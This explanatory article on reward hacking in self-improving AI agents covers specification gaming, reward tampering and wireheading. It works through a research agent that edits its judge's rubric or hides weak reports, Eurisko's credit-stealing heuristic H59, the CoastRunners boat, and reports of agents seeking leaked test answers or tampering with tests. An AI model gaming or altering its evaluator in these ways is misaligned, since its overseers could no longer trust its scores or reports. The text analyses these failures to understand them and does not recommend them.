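# Reward hacking by self-improving agents: when pleasing the evaluator costs less than doing the work

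## Rewards, objectives and systems that change themselves

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted it to measure. The term comes from machine learning, where engineers often build a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it towards higher scores. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe reward hacking as the result of optimising an imperfect stand-in for the intended objective, so that measured performance improves but the objective does not improve with it. The problem is different in systems that improve themselves, because they may be able to alter whatever does the scoring as well as their own behaviour.

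The idea of a self-improving machine goes back to the 1960s. In its classic form, summarised in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a system that upgrades itself becomes better at finding further upgrades, and the cycle repeats. For most of its history the idea was theoretical, but AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building AI systems, so some of the theory can be tested.

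### A research agent and its score

Suppose a company runs a research agent that receives questions and returns reports. The agent uses a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. Ordinary code around the model, called a scaffold or harness, lets it search the literature, run analyses and keep notes. A second language model, the judge, marks each report out of 100 against a rubric, and the company uses the marks to train the agent.

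The mark is the *reward*, the number the agent receives for a piece of work and is trained to increase. The rubric is the *reward function*, the rule that turns a report into a mark. It might give 40 points for claims that the cited sources support, 30 for answering the question and 30 for clarity. The *evaluator* is whatever applies the rule. Here it is the judge model, but in other systems it might be automatic tests, a human reader or the agent itself.

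A rule and whatever applies it can go wrong separately. Suppose the judge can read the report but not the papers it cites. The rubric rightly rewards claims that the sources support, but the judge can check only whether a claim has a citation, so a report full of invented citations earns the same 40 points as an honest one. The rubric can also be at fault even when the judge applies it correctly. This one has no points for novelty, so a well-written report that repeats a textbook gets full marks.

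The company wants reports that are true and help its staff decide something, but nobody can easily measure that on the day a report arrives. The mark is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for those qualities. A proxy may work well for the reports its designers had in mind, but it becomes less reliable once some process searches hard for high marks, because the search will also find kinds of report the designers never thought of.

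The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action, given what it has seen so far. That action might be to open another paper, rerun an analysis or start writing. In a language-model agent, the policy comes from the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training), the scaffold and the instructions.

### Training by reward and planning by utility

Today's language models go through two stages of training. In pretraining they learn to predict text. Reinforcement learning follows, and according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this stage teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. In the running example it would go roughly like this. The agent writes several reports on one question, the judge marks them, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights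 so that the choices behind the better-marked reports become more probable. Over many rounds the algorithm pushes up the expected reward

J(θ) = E[R],

where θ stands for the weights, R for the reward, and E for the average over the reports that an agent with those weights would write. It is the algorithm that does the maximising here. The agent comes out with habits that earned high marks in the past, and it may or may not contain anything that corresponds to a wish for marks.

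Much of the theoretical literature concerns a different kind of agent, an idealised planner. The planner has a *utility function* U, which ranks outcomes in numbers, and a model of the world, which supplies the probability P(o | a) of each outcome o after each action a. For every available action it computes

Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

summing over the outcomes, and it takes the action with the highest total. The best-known formal agent of this kind is AIXI. Everitt and colleagues call it the most intelligent agent under a definition that equates intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. No real computer could run AIXI, which serves as a limiting case for proofs.

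Reward-trained agents and planners can behave alike as long as they only write reports, but they behave differently when the agent itself can be changed. Suppose someone proposes deleting the step in which the research agent checks its citations. In this invented example, reports written with the check average 78 marks, and nine claims in ten are true. Without it, the agent has more time for polish, and reports average 84 marks, but only six claims in ten are true. A planner whose utility function counts true claims predicts both outcomes, ranks them by its current utility function, and keeps the check, but a planner whose utility function is the mark itself deletes it. The reward-trained agent doesn't need to predict anything. If the deletion is ever tried, by accident or as one proposal among hundreds, the training algorithm reinforces it because it raises the average mark from 78 to 84.

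The same forward-looking comparison gives a planner a reason to protect its utility function from change. Everitt and colleagues list goal preservation and self-improvement among the intermediate aims that agents with very different final goals would tend to share. Reinforcement learning agents do not automatically have this reason to protect their goals.

Actual agents fit neither description cleanly. A language model trained with reinforcement learning can also write out a plan, predict what a step will do and read a description of its own evaluator. Results about planners probably apply to it in part, and only experiments can show how much.

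Self-modification also conflicts with an assumption common to both accounts, that the agent is separate from its environment, acting on it and receiving observations from it. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for robots, which are part of the world they act on. It is also unrealistic for software, because the research agent's code, its training data and the judge model are all files on computers, and an agent with enough access can write to them.

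### What a self-improving system can change

*Self-modification* means that a system changes its own code, weights, policy or objective. These are part of a longer scale of things a system might change, from the work it hands over to the standard that anyone, including the system, uses to tell better from worse.

Of the things an agent can change, its *outputs* are the furthest from the agent itself. The research agent can redraft a report after seeing its mark without changing itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes such a test, which the company repeats with every release of its language model, Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April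 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

A system's *training data* shapes what it, or its successor, becomes. If the company trains the next research agent on reports the current one wrote, the new agent can pick up a habit of inventing citations along with the good habits. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, its researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that it "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which the previous model helps to generate data for the next.

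An agent that can write code can also rewrite its *scaffold*, the code around its own model, and several coding agents now do so. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI built one called AIDE². In it, one agent proposes changes to the code of a second agent of the same general design, runs the altered version on a fixed set of tasks, and keeps it if it beats the best version so far. Over eight days the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, including a new search policy and better ways of managing memory. The run was self-improvement only in a loose sense, because the language models inside both agents and the agent that proposed the changes stayed the same throughout.

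Changes to the weights affect the policy directly, and they are much harder to inspect than an edit to a scaffold, which an engineer can read line by line. At present, agents change weights indirectly. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent for improving algorithms, which according to Transformer is used in training the models it runs on. AlphaEvolve improves the procedure that produces new weights but does not write them itself.

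A system that can change its *evaluator* controls how anyone would notice that a change had made things worse. The research agent might edit the rubric, swap the judge for a more lenient one, or help to train the next judge. Such interference is a form of reward tampering. A milder practice is already routine, in which models evaluate work by other models of the same family. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before they are merged, and by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code. The reviewer is useful, as Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that running it on every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Still, an author and a reviewer with the same training may well miss the same things.

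AIDE² is closer to a system that edits its own evaluator. The rule the inner agent uses to choose among its candidate solutions is part of its editable code, and the system rewrote that rule repeatedly during the run. But the system could not edit the selection rule that decided which rewrites were kept, and that rule relied on grades from held-out data that the inner agent never saw.

The *objective* is the most fundamental item on this list and the hardest to locate. For the research agent, it could mean the reward function used in training, the sentence in its instructions that states the task, or whatever aim its weights have come to encode. An agent with permission to edit its own instructions could in principle edit the sentence that states its task, so the scaffold and the objective are less separate than the order of this list implies.

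There is no clear present-day case of a deployed system setting itself a new objective. The nearest example is from April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, though the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

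### How far AI systems already improve AI systems

In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish regular figures on how much of its model research and development Claude does. Claude led 26% of that work at the time, up from almost none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved Claude at least as a collaborator, doing large pieces under close direction. Roughly 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering in August. Claude was not yet fully autonomous.

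OpenAI's account is broadly similar. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

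Researchers disagree about how much all this speeds up progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives METR's estimate of AI's share in the speed-up as 80%, but argues that it falls below 50% once one counts the extra computing power that the company had reason to buy for its faster researchers. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*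 (2026).

The figures on who checks the work may be more relevant to reward hacking. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, they have built tools to track the agents' output and now monitor the pipelines.

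## The thought experiment: when pleasing the evaluator costs less than working

Suppose the research agent can rewrite its own code and keeps any rewrite that raises its average mark. Its owners expect it to become a better researcher, but better research is only one way to earn higher marks. The agent could instead stop doing research and write whatever the judge model tends to mark highly, perhaps confident summaries with long lists of citations. It could also edit the rubric file so that every report gets full marks. If one of these routes yields more marks than research does for the same computing power, the agent will tend to end up taking it, because it keeps whatever scores best. Later rounds of self-improvement then make the agent better at earning high marks from the judge or at exploiting the altered rubric. This is a *degenerate loop*, a cycle in which the score stays high or rises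 while useful output falls towards nothing.

The argument rests on five premises:

1. A score guides the system, either because a training algorithm adjusts the system towards higher scores or because the system uses the score to choose its own actions and modifications.
2. The system can affect the score by some route other than doing the work.
3. That route costs less per point than the work does.
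4. The system finds the route, whether by planning or by accident.
5. Nothing in how the system judges changes to itself counts against taking the route.

These premises don't require the system to want a high score. A reward-trained agent can meet all five without planning anything, just as it could lose its citation check without planning to. The premises also don't require a particular level of intelligence. A more intelligent system is more likely to find a shortcut (premise 4). It is also more likely to notice that the shortcut defeats the purpose of its work, but that only helps if the system gives the purpose some weight when it decides (premise 5).

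Premise 3 compares the effort of pleasing the judge with the effort of doing the work, so a general improvement in ability may not affect it. An agent that becomes ten times faster at both research and flattering the judge faces the same choice as before. The comparison changes when one ability improves faster than the other, for instance when a new version of the agent has seen thousands of the judge's past marks and learned what the judge favors.

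### A worked example with a compute budget

Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on what the agent can spend. Let the agent have a budget of B units of compute. A genuine task costs 10 units and scores 8 points half the time and nothing otherwise, so work earns 0.4 points a unit on average. Content written to please the evaluator costs 1 unit and scores 6 points. Editing the evaluator costs 50 units once, and from then on every unit yields 1,000 points. The expected scores are:

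- doing the work: 0.4B
- pleasing the evaluator: 6B
- editing the evaluator: 1,000(B − 50), for budgets above 50 units

Pleasing content beats work by fifteen to one at every budget. An agent with less than 50 units cannot afford the edit at all, and one with slightly more has too little left over to profit from it. The two shortcuts earn the same when

6B = 1,000(B − 50),

which gives B = 50,000/994, or about 50.3 units. Pleasing content wins below that figure and editing wins above it. The agent completes no tasks in either case.

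The owners wanted self-improvement, so the example should also include an honest upgrade. Suppose the agent can use 30 units to improve its methods so that every attempt at a task succeeds, which doubles its earnings from work to 0.8 points per unit. If the only alternative is to keep working as before, the upgrade earns the agent more points overall on any budget above 60 units.

| Strategy | Score from 40 units | Score from 100 units | Tasks completed with 100 units |
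|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 16 | 40 | 5 |
| Upgrade, then do the work | 8 | 56 | 7 |
| Please the evaluator | 240 | 600 | 0 |
| Edit the evaluator | cannot afford it | 50,000 | 0 |

With 100 units, the upgraded agent is the most useful of the four, but it scores less than a tenth as much as the one that writes pleasing content. To match that score, it would have to finish a task in 1.33 units instead of 10, even if it never failed. Improving the evaluator is another way to close the gap. If the evaluator gave zero to any pleasing content it recognised, it would have to recognise more than 14 of every 15 pieces before useful work scored higher.

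Which strategy the agent finds also depends on how it searches. A planner that can do the calculation above will choose the edit once it has 51 units of compute. A system that learns by trial and error would probably discover pleasing content early, because that earns reward after a single unit. It would probably discover the edit late, if ever, because the first 50 units earn nothing, which makes a partial edit look like the worst possible use of compute.

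The example also assumes that the score has no upper limit. If the score were capped at 300 points, an agent could reach the cap with 50 units of pleasing content, and the edit would never be worth making. The agent would still have no reason to do the work, because earning 300 points that way would take 750 units.

*Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a short forum post, asks why a superintelligent agent rewarded for each paperclip would bother to turn the world into paperclips when it could increase the reward number directly, in a loop. On this view, the most common failure of advanced AI would be that it "bricks" itself, becoming unresponsive and uninterested in anything else. The post adds that safeguards around the reward function would get weaker as the agent became more intelligent. In the budget example, this means the edit would take fewer units. If it took 5 instead of 50, editing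 would beat working on any budget above about 5.03. However, the post assumes premise 5, that an agent able to make the edit would also choose to make it.

### Eurisko and the heuristic that took the credit

A small version of this problem occurred in Eurisko, an early-1980s program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built to make discoveries in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. Its predecessor, AM, had rediscovered a good deal of elementary mathematics before its results declined. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's account that draws on conversations with Lenat, reports that the share of AM's new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM chose where to look using heuristics, or rules of thumb, which suited the simple ideas it had started with but failed on the more complex ones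 it had built. Lenat wanted Eurisko to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts.

Eurisko therefore stored its heuristics the same way as everything else it knew about, in records with labelled fields called "slots". A heuristic could inspect or alter another, or create a new one. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that even the loop that chose the program's next step was stored this way so that Eurisko could rewrite it, but that attempts to do so always led to bugs.

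The Worth slot held a rating from 0 to 1,000 that reflected how useful a record had been to the program, for instance how little computing time it had wasted and how many interesting analogies had come from it. When several rules applied to a task, Eurisko could favour those with higher Worth, so a good rating gave a rule more chances to run. Another slot recorded the creator of the record, which might be a person or a heuristic.

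One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but when he read the rule he could not see why it was so good. Closer monitoring showed that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson writes that the heuristic performed no useful function and had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". But nothing in Eurisko could have intended to cheat. The program made new heuristics by altering and combining old ones, its ratings helped determine which survived, and H59 happened to collect high ratings.

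The shortcut only required adding a name to a list, which takes a computer almost no time. Real discoveries took much longer. Lenat reports that in its work on mathematics, Eurisko ran for about 500 hours and considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and only 11 were valuable new heuristics. H59 left the rule that turned discoveries into ratings unchanged but supplied it with false information about which heuristics had discovered what, and the rule then worked as designed. Eurisko also had no reliable way to check whether a heuristic had earned its rating through real discoveries, so all five premises held.

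Lenat also checked the results himself. He left Eurisko running overnight, and each morning he deleted heuristics that seemed invalid and rewarded ones he understood and liked. H59 drew attention because its rating was almost perfect. A heuristic that claimed a share in only one discovery out of ten might have received an ordinary rating and stayed in the program much longer.

Finding H59 did not solve the problem, because other heuristics could do the same sort of thing. Lenat found this "generic type of finessing" particularly difficult to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard written in it. Lenat eventually put a small part of the program, the "meta-level", where no heuristic could change it. This blocks the route in premise 2 but does not change how the system judges things.

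Eurisko had a second, odder bug. During an experiment that Lenat calls "daring but ill-advised", it produced a heuristic to the effect that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and by luck it was among the first to be deleted. Johnson describes another sort of mutant that did little except trigger itself repeatedly, which left the program in an infinite loop. Both bugs came from Eurisko's freedom to rewrite itself, as H59 did, but neither raised a score, so not every breakdown in a self-modifying system is reward hacking.

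Eurisko's greatest success also came from finding gaps in rules. Lenat used it to design a fleet for Traveller, a science-fiction war game with more than a hundred pages of rules, and won national tournaments with it in 1981 and 1982. Most opponents in 1981 brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each, while Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. Lenat says the program had found loopholes and had learned little about naval warfare. For example, under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first such hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

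Lenat welcomed these loopholes because he wanted to win a tournament, and its rules determined the winner. With H59, he wanted discoveries, and the program's ratings were only a proxy for them. The search that produced the heuristics could not distinguish the two cases.

The evidence for H59 is thin for such a famous case. It is essentially one paragraph by Lenat, who wrote the program, with no trace of the run or copy of the rule. Johnson's version dates from the same period and probably came from Lenat too. According to LessWrong's reference page on Eurisko, the source code became available only after Lenat's death in August 2023, when it turned up in the archives of the Stanford AI Laboratory. Lenat's paragraph is still good evidence that the five premises can all hold at once in a working program, because nothing in it is hard to believe, but it cannot show how often such heuristics arise.

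### Earlier and later versions of the idea

The argument has no clear single originator, and parts of it predate Eurisko. In Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, the narrator reads a history of thinking machines that mentions "Chapulier's Rule", or the law of least resistance. A dim machine does what it is told, but a clever one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or get out of it, and some clever machines pretend to be stupid so that people leave them alone. Lem's machines compare the effort each option takes, as in premise 3, but they have no score to raise and avoiding work is itself their goal.

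Marvin Minsky (1984), one of the founders of AI research, warned of a different danger, that people who hand their responsibilities to machines may learn too late that the machines have misinterpreted their goals. He compared this to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* and *The Monkey's Paw*, old stories in which a wish comes true in a form that nobody wanted. His warning covers the gap between what people ask for and what they want, but it doesn't include an easy route to a score or a machine that changes itself.

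In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length study of how to design AI that benefits people, Yudkowsky (2001) uses Eurisko to introduce a general version of the problem. After quoting Lenat on H59 and on the heuristic that rejected heuristics of its own kind, Yudkowsky warns that a system that can modify itself may wreck its own goals or spread "content which exploits the goal system". The second danger resembles the pleasing content of the budget example. Yudkowsky calls the problem the oldest in the field.

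Yudkowsky thought that Lenat's protected layer would probably work in the early stages of any AI but would not last. The alternative was to have the AI itself treat any change to its goal system as suspect and avoid making any until it could predict their effects. A young AI would behave much as if the code were locked. As it came to understand what its goal system was for, it could start making changes that improved that system.

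The proposal depends on a claim about how a mature AI would judge a shortcut. Yudkowsky argues that if the AI imagines a future in which its pleasure signal is enormous because its goal system has broken down, it will judge that future by its current goals. It will see a design flaw and react with "Uh oh", which contradicts premise 5. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to parts of a system. If an AI gives a subgoal a 90% chance of serving the main goal, raising the stored figure to 100% would bring that subgoal more time and resources but take them from the AI's other goals. A central process that looks far enough ahead would therefore reject the change.

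Without such a process, one part of a program can raise its own standing at the expense of the whole, as H59 did in Eurisko. Yudkowsky notes that Eurisko was not intelligent enough to predict the results of altering its code. But foresight is not enough, because an AI that had learned to value the signal could look just as far ahead and still approve of the broken goal system, like the planner whose utility function is the mark itself.

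Yampolskiy (2014) surveyed the literature in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and called the problem still unsolved for rational self-improving systems above a certain capacity, although many researchers thought such machines would choose to leave their reward alone.

The best-known short version of this thought experiment is a joke that the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach posted in 2018. His "Lebowski Theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, holds that a superintelligent AI will never "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on the blog kottke.org, presents it as a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. Bach's AI would instead change itself so that it no longer had the goal of making paperclips,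 because that would be easier.

Despite its name, the theorem has no proof, and most AI safety researchers reject it, according to *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong that sets out the arguments on both sides. Suppose a chess machine keeps a count of its wins in memory. The usual objection is that a machine with a rich understanding of the world will know what winning at chess means and see that changing the counter wins no games. A defender of the theorem can reply that if the designers reward the machine for the number in the counter, its knowledge of what they intended is just another fact about the world and doesn't affect what it does.

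The defender's second reply is that if designers can make a machine understand "winning at chess" so well that it refuses every way of tampering with its own counter, they should also be able to make it understand "do no harm". The catastrophe that worries them would then be less likely too. *The Lebowski Theorem* suggests that designers will have many chances to get the safeguards wrong, and that a single failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. This answers the defender's point about catastrophe, but it doesn't show that a machine will refuse to tamper with its counter, which depends on how the machine got its goals.

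One commenter on the post objects to the words "bother" and "harder", and asks whether the argument assumes a lazy AI. It doesn't have to, because any agent with limited compute must compare what each unit of it will achieve, and the calculations above don't include a dislike of effort. The same commenter points out that many people pursue goals far harder than getting drugs. This is a better objection, because those people judge the drugs by what they care about now, and an AI that judged changes to itself in the same way would not meet premise 5.

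Another commenter offers a weaker version of the theorem, in which an AI that knows it must not tamper with its reward function or its senses will still look for the easiest route that isn't forbidden. Nobody can be sure that a list of forbidden shortcuts is complete. Banning every shortcut would also stop the AI from finding new solutions, and that ability is much of its value. The commenter adds that parts of an AI may target its reward mechanism to appear more useful than they are, as departments do in a bureaucracy. In Eurisko, the heuristic H59 had done much the same by the early 1980s.

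## Specification gaming, reward tampering and wireheading told apart

The research agent in the thought experiment has two shortcuts to higher marks. Writing whatever the judge likes is *specification gaming*, because the agent meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose, without changing the objective or how it is measured. Editing the rubric is *reward tampering*, because it interferes with the process that produces the reward. Both are reward hacking, but they need different repairs, since a better rubric doesn't help if the agent can overwrite it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, argue that the reward hacking seen so far calls for rewards that better capture what designers want, while manipulation of the measurement calls for systems whose agents cannot control their own reward signals.

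### What the agent leaves intact

An agent can tamper with the rule that produces its reward or with the information the rule receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The rule that rewards arrival is unchanged, but it now uses a false position. Eurisko's heuristic H59 also tampered with inputs when it added its name to discoveries it had not made.

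*Wireheading* means securing the reward signal directly, so that events in the world no longer affect it. It is an extreme form of tampering, and an agent can rewrite its reward function without wireheading. Everitt and colleagues built a small simulated world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want only diamonds there, but the agent can step on tiles that switch the value of each object between +1 and −1. An agent that maximises reward does best by setting both values to +1 and then pushing both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. This is tampering but not wireheading, because the agent must still move objects to earn reward.

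The research agent could do any of the following:

| What the agent does | Name | Rule | Inputs | What the mark now depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pads reports with citations the judge likes | Specification gaming | Intact | Intact | How the report looks to the judge |
| Swaps its report for an expert's before marking | Input tampering | Intact | Falsified | The expert's work |
| Edits the rubric to give all 100 points for clarity | Reward function tampering | Changed | Intact | Clear writing, true or not |
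| Writes "100" into the record of marks every time | Wireheading | Bypassed | Bypassed | Nothing the agent finds or writes |

### The boat race

The standard example of a degenerate loop without tampering comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which OpenAI describes training an agent by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect success in the race and included the game in an internal benchmark.

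The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its approach to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The boat hit the targets and the game counted them correctly, so the score was not falsified. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) traces the fault to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. Shaping makes learning easier, but it can change which behaviour earns the most reward, and here circling earned more reward than racing.

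### Rats, electrodes and the word "wireheading"

The idea of wireheading comes from an accident at McGill University in the early 1950s. James Olds, a psychologist, was stimulating rats' brains through implanted electrodes, with technical help from Peter Milner, a graduate student. According to Olds's own account, quoted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), one electrode missed its target in the midbrain and landed in another nerve pathway. Olds gave that rat a mild shock whenever it went to one corner of a large box, and it kept going back. By the next day it seemed even keener to return. The experimenters could then steer the rat to almost any spot by giving it a shock for each step in the right direction.

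They tested the strength of the effect on a rat that had gone without food for 24 hours. Both arms of a T-shaped runway held food, and the rat received stimulation halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point and stop, and never went on to the food. In later tests, rats could press a lever to stimulate themselves. After two to five minutes of learning, the first animal pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter turned off the current half an hour later, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

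Olds and Milner published the discovery in 1954. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven later imagined people with similar implants and, in a 1969 novella, called them "wireheads". AI researchers borrowed the word for machines that take over their own reward signals.

Food normally produces reward in an animal's brain, and the electrode produced it without the food, much like writing "100" into the record of marks. But the comparison with machines is imperfect because the rats did not modify themselves; the experimenters put in the wire and connected the lever. Critics suggested that the current might have activated brain areas that control feeding. In 1971 Olds and two colleagues used much finer electrodes and found some places where stimulation led only to eating, some where it led only to drinking, and others where rats sought stimulation for its own sake. Thompson concludes that the brain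 has a partly separate reward system.

### How gaming can turn into tampering

A self-modifying agent that keeps whatever raises its average mark can move from gaming to tampering without changing its method. In an invented run, the research agent might keep four edits:

1. It changes its writing instructions to ask for a more confident tone.
2. It changes its formatting code to leave out the section on limitations, because the judge tends to deduct marks for doubt.
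3. It changes the code that submits reports so that weak ones never reach the judge.
4. It changes the rubric to give 90 points for citations instead of 40.

Edits 1 and 2 are gaming, since the judge still marks every report by the original rubric. Edits 3 and 4 are tampering, since edit 3 gives the judge false information about the agent's work and edit 4 changes the rubric. The agent tests every edit only by comparing average marks, so it treats the rubric like any other file that affects the score.

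How far the agent gets depends on what it can reach and how many resources each route takes. In the budget example, an agent with a growing budget would eventually switch from pleasing the evaluator to editing it. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a similar progression for an AI that earns reward when a human observer sees an apricot on a plate. The AI might make cheap fake apricots that fool the observer, gain control of the button that delivers its reward, or alter the connection between the button and what it senses.

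Blocking the easier routes can also push an agent towards worse ones. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that current agents often escalate this way. Agents that cannot find leaked test answers on the web may look for the test's source code. If developers restrict access to the code, the agents look for workarounds or copies on other sites. Some agents interfere with the tests themselves.

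An agent can tamper with its reward using only the actions its designers gave it. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. Like the boat, it would only be pressing the game's controls, but afterwards the score counter would no longer record how well it had played.

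Tampering can be harder to correct than gaming. If the company finds that its agent has been padding reports, it can write a better rubric and regrade the old reports. But once the agent has changed the rubric, it judges its next edits by the new version. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about reward functions in general, since the agent receives no penalty from the original function after it has been replaced.

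### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares two reward functions, which one can think of as the proxy and the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) the average it earns under the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, such that

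J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ improves the measured score but makes the real outcome worse. If no two available policies are like this, the pair of reward functions is *unhackable*. If the company wants true claims, the research agent's marks are hackable, because when the agent drops its citation check (moving from π to π′), its average mark rises from 78 to 84 but fewer of its claims are true.

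A proxy can leave out something the owner values and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

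The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else averages 1 point on the proxy and 1 for the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 for the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though the second is better for the owner.

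Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. A policy's average reward is the sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the rewards. Random choice lets the agent change those frequencies by tiny amounts. For any other proxy, some small change will raise either the average proxy reward or the average true reward and lower the other. The problem remains even among policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy.

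The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. As long as the policies do not all behave alike, every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that ranks them somewhat differently but still distinguishes between some of them. A proxy that is safe for one set may not be safe for a larger one, because adding policies can create a pair that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, and can never remove such a pair. Self-modification adds policies, so a rubric safe for the original research agent may be unsafe for its successors.

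The theorem shows that a bad exchange exists, but not that training will find it or that it will do much harm. A disagreement of a thousandth of a point is enough to make a pair of reward functions hackable. The definition also treats both directions alike, so a proxy can fail because some excellent policy scores badly on it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", noting that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a way to solve climate change. Their proofs assume a finite environment in which the reward depends only on the current state and action.

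Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent's policy before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. A reference policy that cleans each room with probability one half gives the robot's owner 1.5 points on average. Training the robot on the attic-and-bedroom proxy raises this to at least 2, so the proxy isn't hackable by this definition, even though the robot can act at random.

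Neither definition separates specification gaming from reward tampering, because both compare rewards with true results. An agent could produce the same gap by padding its reports, which is gaming, or by editing the rubric, which is tampering.

### Borderline cases

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) tests the term on an AI that earns reward for increasing air pressure. He counts it as wireheading if the AI rewrites its reward counter, changes the counter's input, or threatens the people who decide what that input should be. He also counts taking over the world's barometers, or building a small dome around each one and pumping in air. He doesn't count filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, because that really does raise the pressure, but it is still a serious failure, since the point was presumably to give people better weather.

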